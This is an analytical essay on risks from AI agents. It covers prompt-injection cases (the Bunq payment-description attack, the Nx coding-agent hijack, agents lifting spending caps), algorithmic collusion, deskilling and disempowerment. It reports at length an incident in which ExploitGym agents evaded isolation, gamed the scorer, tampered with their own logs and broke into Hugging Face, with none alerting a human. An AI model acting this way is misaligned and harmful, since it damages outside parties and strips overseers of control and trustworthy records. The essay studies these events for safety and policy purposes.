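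The Zero Energy range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review the design. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

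Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms.
- One set of Windows security features was off because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
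- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other conditions made the task harder for the models. They had no internet access, and a small network offers fewer ways in, though it is also easier to navigate. The institute treats the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

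The test therefore shows that these models can get through a hardened network on their own, but not that they could stay undetected in one with an active security team. The institute also did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, the most important factor for misuse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets security users who want fewer restrictions.

Such safeguards probably delay misuse more than they prevent it, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months in the institute's ranges. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. The institute considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than its results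 on narrower tasks because it rests on fewer scenarios.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can hijack an agent by placing instructions in text it will read, without owning the agent or breaking into the system that runs it. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching its user's inbox, where one email contains instructions to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply because the user's request and the email both reach it as text.

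Computer scientists have known a version of this problem for decades. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some of its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used authority given by one party on behalf of another.

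The compiler could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the user was allowed to write to that file. A language-model agent is harder to fix because its instructions arrive in ordinary language, mixed with the documents it has to read, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences come from someone entitled to give orders. Checking the agent's own permissions does not help, because the agent has permission to forward the messages. The mail server cannot distinguish the request from any other from the same account.

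The security company Blue41 found that the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, could be hijacked through a payment's description. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a customer two cents with instructions in the description. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

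The customer would still have had to fall for that message. An agent that can make payments would remove this last human check, and many people now give agents such access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected customers' personal agents operating inside accounts. Anyone who hijacked one of these agents could do whatever it was allowed to do.

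Current models remain vulnerable to hijacking. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tricked agents into transferring users' money (PYMNTS, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds*, 2026). Nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps, though this does not show how often an attack on any one model succeeds. Anthropic concedes that there is no rigorous standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on their own systems.

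Even a low success rate may be little comfort, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Repeating the same message would probably succeed less often, since a model that resists it once is likely to resist it again. An attacker who varies the message or sends it to many agents comes closer to this figure.

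### Demonstrations and losses

The Bunq attack was a proof of concept, so the harm was demonstrated but not realised. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 92 of the 110 attacks or attempts observed in the wild.

This contrast mostly reflects how events are discovered. Researchers try to report a flaw before it harms anyone, while a real attack is more likely to be noticed after it has done damage. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it cannot show how many criminals use it. A lack of documented losses does not prove safety either, because the victim of a hijacked agent may see only a valid payment made by their own software.

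Attackers have hijacked people's own agents in attacks that caused real losses. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When the malicious code found a coding agent on a developer's machine, it ran the agent with an instruction to search for files that might hold secrets. More than 2,000 credentials leaked, and the attackers used some of them to make private code public. The malicious code also collected credentials without the agents' help, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed to the theft.

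The Nx attack began with a tainted component and became a hijacking when the component sent instructions to an agent. Filtering every incoming email would not have protected a company, because its developers had installed the malicious code themselves. The company would have needed to check new versions before installing them and keep valuable credentials out of reach of both the component and the agent. Agents can also publish tainted components, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its malicious package on PyPI.

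### Talking a shop into giving goods away

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and staff talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. It is hard to say whether a customer who does this to a real shop is misusing the agent or hijacking it. The customer is using the agent, which suggests misuse. But the shop delegated the task and bears the loss, and to the shop the customer is a third party whose messages redirected the agent.

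Whether a customer has hijacked a shop's AI agent depends on what the customer says. A customer who haggles hard and gets a foolish discount has done nothing wrong if the agent was free to set prices. A customer who falsely claims that the last delivery never arrived is committing an old kind of fraud, which might fool a human assistant too. A customer who writes a message that poses as an order from the shop's owner is hijacking the agent, because the customer is falsely claiming the owner's authority. This is hijacking even if the customer types the message openly instead of hiding it in a document.

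The shop can protect itself without deciding how to classify the incident. If the payment software rejects any price below a set minimum unless an employee approves it, a customer can't get free goods by charming the agent or forging an order.

### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

That remedy is ordinary security engineering, and some experts think the whole problem can be handled the same way. The NCSC found in November that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with agents was new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

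This describes the attacks up to that point well, but it fits the Zero Energy result a week later less well. That network followed many recommended practices, and the models got in by doing original research. Nobody was watching the network's alarms, however, so good monitoring might still have stopped them. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for all organisations. Hijacking is also only partly an ordinary problem. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage, but Anthropic accepts that even several layers of defence cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection.

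Anthropic justifies releasing models that attackers can misuse on the grounds that defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for flaws. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

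Defenders, however, cannot use agents as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, points out that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while defensive work often has none. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

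Chismon's argument applies more to changing live systems than to looking for flaws, and the institute's staff looked for flaws in a staging copy. Agents may therefore find weaknesses much faster than organisations can safely repair them. Attackers can search for the same weaknesses in the meantime, so the benefit to defenders depends heavily on how quickly people test and install fixes.

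## Harms that arise among many agents

Testing a single agent, however thoroughly, can miss harms that arise when many agents act at once. Suppose a million people let personal agents manage their savings, and each agent moves its user's money at the first sign that a bank is in trouble. This is sensible for any one customer. But if all the agents act on the same false rumour within a minute, a sound bank can run out of cash, even though no agent has exceeded its authority or been hijacked.

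Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two of the bank's own agents might each assume that the other has answered an applicant.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might both hold out for a better price until the sale falls through.
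- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Conflict can occur even if every agent does exactly what its user wants, because the users may want incompatible things.

A cascade, in which one agent's error becomes another's input, can happen whatever the agents' goals are. Suppose one of the bank's agents reads payslips, a second works out what each applicant can afford and a third releases the money. If the first mistakes a yearly salary for a monthly one, the second will calculate that the applicant can afford a huge loan and the third will pay it out, though neither has made an error of its own. The error also becomes harder to spot, since the second agent receives it as an ordinary entry in the bank's records. Hammond and colleagues treat the spread of errors as a risk factor that can lead to any of the three failures they describe. *Agentic Copyright,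 Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts cascades among the most serious risks from groups of agents.

Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than the bank expects. If each agent misreads 1% of payslips and their errors are independent, both will misread the same payslip only once in 10,000. But if both run on the same model and misread the same layouts, both could still be wrong once in 100.

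### High prices without an agreement

Two shops sell the same product, and each has an agent that sets the price every morning. The table gives the day's profit for shop A and then shop B.

| | B's price is high | B's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| A's price is high | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A's price is low | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

On any single day, a low price earns A more whatever B does (14 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 2). The same is true for B, so both should charge the low price and earn 6. But the agents meet every day and can see each other's prices. Suppose each keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, and then stays low for good. Undercutting now earns an extra 4 today and costs 4 on every later day. If an agent values tomorrow's profit at a fraction δ of today's, undercutting doesn't pay when

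4 ≤ 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which holds if δ is at least 0.5. Both agents can then earn 10 a day at their customers' expense without exchanging a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms learning to charge more than the competitive price. The best-known evidence is a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

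Simulated shops are simpler than real ones, but some evidence comes from actual markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The algorithms may have learned not to undercut each other, or both stations may have taken advice from the same supplier. Prices can also rise across all sellers when one seller's software reacts faster than its rivals' software.

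Sara Fish and colleagues found in experiments that language models can also reach high prices without being instructed to collude. In another experiment, model-run firms with lasting memory divided up a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate that experiment.

It is uncertain how much of this collusion would survive in a real market. Most of the research covers only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion also weakens when the agents differ, for example in patience. In the example above, an agent with a δ of 0.9 would keep its price high, but a rival with a δ of 0.3 would undercut it. Collusion would not be weakened in this way if the shops all used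 the same model with similar instructions.

### RealPage's shared advice

The largest legal case about pricing algorithms concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Chan and colleagues had already cited rent-setting software in 2023 as an example of systemic harm. According to the lawsuit described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly used the data to suggest prices to competing landlords and pushed them to accept its suggestions automatically.

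Because one adviser could see all the landlords' data and influence all their prices, the alleged harm did not require several agents to learn from one another's behaviour. Rico (2025) reports that, under a settlement with the US Justice Department, landlords could no longer use the software to track one another through confidential data. This remedy addresses a shared adviser, but it would not affect the two shops' agents, which need only see each other's public prices.

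A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Around the end of September, a court refused to dismiss the case that Illinois and other states are still pursuing. By early November, a court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled with the renters deny wrongdoing. A settlement doesn't establish how much the software raised rents, so the case is weaker evidence of the size of the harm than the sum suggests.

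### How 1,200 isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

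The agents had been leaving messages for about two months. OpenAI's technical report traces the habit to a training run in May, when an agent could not reach a file it needed. The agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Others found such notes and began to add their own. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it offline. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

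On the evening of 8 July, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It created a folder in the new store and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!", and within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

Many of these agents also had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Participation also rose when OpenAI allowed agents more reasoning. Both findings suggest that agents turned to the board after legitimate attempts had failed.

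Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag, so they set out to make their cheating look legitimate. This was an elaborate case of specification gaming. Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale tests of such tampering.

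### From a message board to an attack

On 9 July, an agent that the investigators call PHASEONE[big] joined the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] divided the research into projects and assigned them to other agents, many of which delegated parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

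The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers reveal private files. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server. Coordinators assigned newcomers to particular parts of the work. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

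Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not most of their reasoning, and it believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning, and they used a language model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels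 closely, but their reading is more plausible than Hugging Face's because the agents could already generate the flags. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scoring worked.

### Risks taken for the group

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One volunteered on the board to try to force a reset of its environment. It never reported back, and the others warned one another not to repeat the test. Several agents rigged their environments to send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted their answers, when they would no longer be running and could not use it themselves.

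Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One such volunteer promised to disable its own target program, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could "save hundreds", and the volunteer apparently went ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget gave in to similar pressure, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

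That last remark makes the behaviour look less selfless. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they had not earned and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. But others shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators saw little sign of agents holding back effort to benefit from others' work.

OpenAI's training partly explains this. The company had taught its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels instead, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious violations, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

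### What the agents wrote about ethics

The agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then continued. The investigators found one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

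Agents could also restrain one another by objecting to a plan. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, and a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent dropped the plan. The veto apparently came from the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the way into the company's servers, which suggests that it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

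A search of the records of about 1,300 agents found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### The damage and its discovery

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and harvested credentials for other internal services. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a live product.

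The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the security tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It still had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was therefore limited partly because of what the agents were looking for, and agents with the same access but a different goal could have done far more harm.

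Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. On 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems, OpenAI first found evidence that its agents were involved in the break-in. It made this public a day later.

OpenAI had switched off many of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. The company ran those experiments itself, and they don't show how well the safeguards would work among hundreds of agents urging one another on.

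### What the investigators could not check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They traced a sample of messages and estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. The earlier training runs and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems were outside their scope, so the account of those events relies on OpenAI's statements.

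The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made the group look more impressive or better intentioned than it was. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have detected them. The number of messages and the sequence of the break-in are therefore much more certain than the findings about motives. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements, though they stand by their conclusions.

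### What only the group could do

A group of agents broke into Hugging Face, but a single agent might have been able to do it. Individual agents made the main discoveries, and a capable one with enough time could perhaps have made them all. The group went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, but speed alone doesn't show that the work required a group.

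The experiments that ended an agent's run are better evidence. An agent that crashes its own environment learns nothing from the result, and one that submits its answer stops before it can see how the scorer works. But one agent could take the risk while others read the outcome on the board. One volunteer's experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to plan their own attempts. An isolated agent, however capable, could have done this only if OpenAI had let it start again with its memory intact.

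Wijk and colleagues think that agents of similar ability working alone, even for a very long time, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. Nobody has tested this by giving fully isolated agents the same total budget as the group.

Hammond and colleagues warn that a group of agents may acquire goals that none of its members has, which they call emergent agency. The board comes close to an example, because hundreds of agents worked on a general cheat that many of them could never use, even though OpenAI had given each agent its own task. But training had already given the agents a habit of helping one another, and they shared an interest in passing impossible tasks. This may be enough to explain what they did, without a separate group goal.

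The group was also worse than a single competent agent in some ways. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and accidentally impersonated each other. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Their largest mistake was a kind of cascade, in which agents used notes and warnings to pass on the belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. This belief shaped nearly everything they did afterwards. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check. Any of the agents could have passed its impossible task by submitting the flag the group had worked out on the first night.

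## Harms that build up slowly: changed preferences, lost skills and lost control

The attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days and left records that investigators could read, but slower harms may not leave such clear evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that systemic, delayed harms, which spread through a society and appear long after their cause, may be more insidious than immediate ones. A borrower whose loan becomes unaffordable after three years can still trace that delayed harm to a decision. But if a million people each lose a little skill every month, there may be no decision to trace the loss to, and each month's loss may be too small to give anyone reason to complain.

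### Why a long horizon rewards changing the user

Suppose a recommender can show a user two kinds of content. Ordinary content suits the user's current tastes and gets 0.30 clicks a day. The other kind gets 0.25 clicks a day for the first five days, but it gradually shifts the user's tastes, and from the sixth day it gets 0.45.

| Days counted | Clicks from ordinary content | Clicks from taste-shifting content |
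|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

A recommender scored by the day selects ordinary content, while one scored over 20 days selects content that changes the user's preferences, with the switch at day seven. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the recommender needs no concept of taste. It only has to learn which sequence of content earns more clicks, and clicks are a proxy that doesn't reflect how the user came to click.

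Scoring the recommender by the day may not stop it from shifting users' tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive that is present, because changing users would raise the score, from one that is revealed, because the training method lets the system learn to act on it. Daily scoring leaves the incentive present and is meant to keep it hidden. But if the company runs several daily-scored recommenders for 20 days and copies whichever earned the most clicks, one that happens to show the taste-shifting content will win. The company's selection process then favors changing users' tastes, even though none of the recommenders plans ahead.

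Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A program that maximizes only its score on the present turn should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection, because it did not separate the effect of its present move from that of its previous one.

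In a simulated news site, the same selection method made the recommender better at predicting clicks and changed readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that reading about a topic always increased interest in it, the experiment doesn't show how easily real readers' interests change. The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

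Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by encouraging those tastes. The table gives the total value of the content each user chose, judged first by the user's tastes at the time and then by the tastes the user started with.

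| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement, with content that users would have found worthless before their tastes changed. The short-horizon one also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to agree. They also chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

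A penalty also requires a definition of unwanted change. People's tastes change naturally, sometimes because they hear a good argument, and a system that prevented this would also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared each user's tastes with those the user would have developed under random recommendations. This baseline is usable, but few people would consider random content natural.

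### Evidence from real users

Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether social media worsens mental health, political polarisation and the spread of false news. Field experiments on politics have also had mixed results.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left became less polarised on political issues and somewhat happier, but knew less about the news. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how prominently hostile partisan posts appeared in people's feeds on X. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

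By contrast, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Levi Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least.

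These results are compatible. Leaving a platform is a bigger change than reordering its posts, and three months may be too short for a delayed harm to appear or fade. An experiment that changes only some people's feeds also cannot detect a systemic effect, because everyone around them still uses the old ones. The Piccardi experiment shows that ranking can change feelings slightly, but the researchers chose how to rank the posts. None of the four studies compared a recommender trained for long-run engagement with one trained for immediate clicks, so the incentive in the simulations is a well-founded concern, but no one has yet measured harm from it.

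Personal agents warrant more caution than feeds because an agent that summarises its user's news, drafts replies and does the shopping has many more ways to influence that user. If its developer judges it by how often the user accepts its suggestions, it can score better either by learning what the user wants or by making the user easier to please.

### Skills that people stop using

Agents used at work may change people's skills as well as their preferences. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to anticipate such risks job by job. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks across 209 occupations from a US government database and had a language model write up to five risk scenarios for each, producing 8,356 in total. Forty-five workers rated a sample from their own occupations 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. The researchers then added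 233 real incidents and test failures and sorted everything into 15 categories.

Erroneous actions by agents, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, made up 30.6% of the generated scenarios. Capability erosion came second with 21.3%, and 97% of those scenarios involved an agent that assisted a worker instead of replacing one. In most of them, workers lost judgement more than manual skill and no longer questioned or checked the agent's output.

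La Malfa and colleagues conclude that most workplace risks arise from how agents and people work together, but their figures for each category add up to just under half of the scenarios (about 47%) for human interaction. The rest arose from the technology itself or from wider effects on organisations and society. The researchers also instructed the model to consider human interaction, which must have affected the count. They warn that the percentages describe their collection of scenarios, not how often anything happens in real workplaces. The study is more useful as a list of what to look for, because incident databases seldom record gradual harms such as a skill fading over five years.

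The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its operators get at the work they must take over when it fails. Suppose the loan agent makes a mistake in 10% of files and a practised officer catches nine in ten, so that 1% of files go out wrong. The agent then improves until it makes a mistake in 1% of files. The officer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches just three in ten, so 0.7% of files go out wrong. The bank is better off on an ordinary day, but if a new kind of application pushes the agent's error rate back up to 10%, 7% of files go out wrong, seven times as many as when the officer was in practice.

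Some measurements suggest that such losses occur. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

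Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The experiment did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

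Neither study involved an agent. The colonoscopy tool is a predictive model that highlights part of an image, and the doctor does everything else, so people can lose skills without using an agent. Agents could plausibly make the loss worse, because they take over whole tasks and leave people less to practise, but showing this would require a trial that compares agents with simpler tools. Losing a skill matters when people still need it to judge the agent's work or to manage without the agent. Not every loss is harmful. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly, because calculators are dependable and easy to replace.

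### Power leaving everyone

Lost judgement becomes a political problem when it affects the people who are supposed to control institutions. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Chan and colleagues argue that a community governs itself only if its members can understand why decisions were made. By this argument, a town whose AI agent sets taxes for reasons nobody can follow has lost some of its self-government, even if the taxes are excellent.

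Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into an argument about the economy, culture and the state. David Krueger is a co-author of that paper, of the 2020 experiments and of the 2023 paper, so the three are not fully independent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These systems serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and cooperation.
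2. AI will do more and more of that work, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that do not.
3. As the systems need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. The systems then follow their remaining incentives, some of which are bad for people, and AI may follow those more effectively.
5. Loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
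6. People could therefore lose, perhaps for good, the ability to command resources or affect what happens.

No AI system in this argument has to seek power or disobey anyone. Each agent may do exactly what its user asked.

History supports the third premise. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and one that needs them as soldiers must worry about whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live off oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. They expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to be similar. But this outcome is not fixed, since Norway had firm democratic institutions before it found oil and still has them.

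Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking say in what the economy produces, though they may live comfortably on dividends or state payments. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment requires only that the trends in the second and third premises continue for some time. Absolute disempowerment also requires the much stronger assumption that governments fail to protect their own populations from extreme hardship.

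### Power gathering in a few hands

Power might instead pass to a small group of people. This version of the argument has different premises:

1. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable agents.
2. Those who rule, or want to, have always needed many other people to carry out their orders.
3. Some of those people refuse, resign or warn others, which limits what a leader can do.
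4. Agents could do their jobs without refusing.
5. Whoever controls the agents could then take or keep power with very little support.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues supported the first premise by arguing that companies already produced most large-scale results in machine learning, and that agency was likely to come more from scale than from new ideas. They also expected agents to extend the influence of the "coding elite" to tasks earlier software could not do, such as running a business or setting national economic policy.

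The fourth premise distinguishes agents from earlier technology more than the others do. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If agents that always comply replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real officials watch one another, so their choices are far from independent, but replacing them with such agents would still make the order more likely to be carried out.

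*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, and suggests that AI-controlled forces could make coups more likely. It draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe three dangers. A leader could commission agents that are loyal to one person instead of the law. A developer could build in a secret loyalty that remains after the agents are sold to a government. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

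Making agents more obedient would prevent most overreach, but it would not prevent the concentration of power, because an agent that never exceeds its instructions also never refuses an order, as a human soldier might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes cases in which the technology behaves as its operators intend. It adds that concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

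### Revoking, adapting and competing

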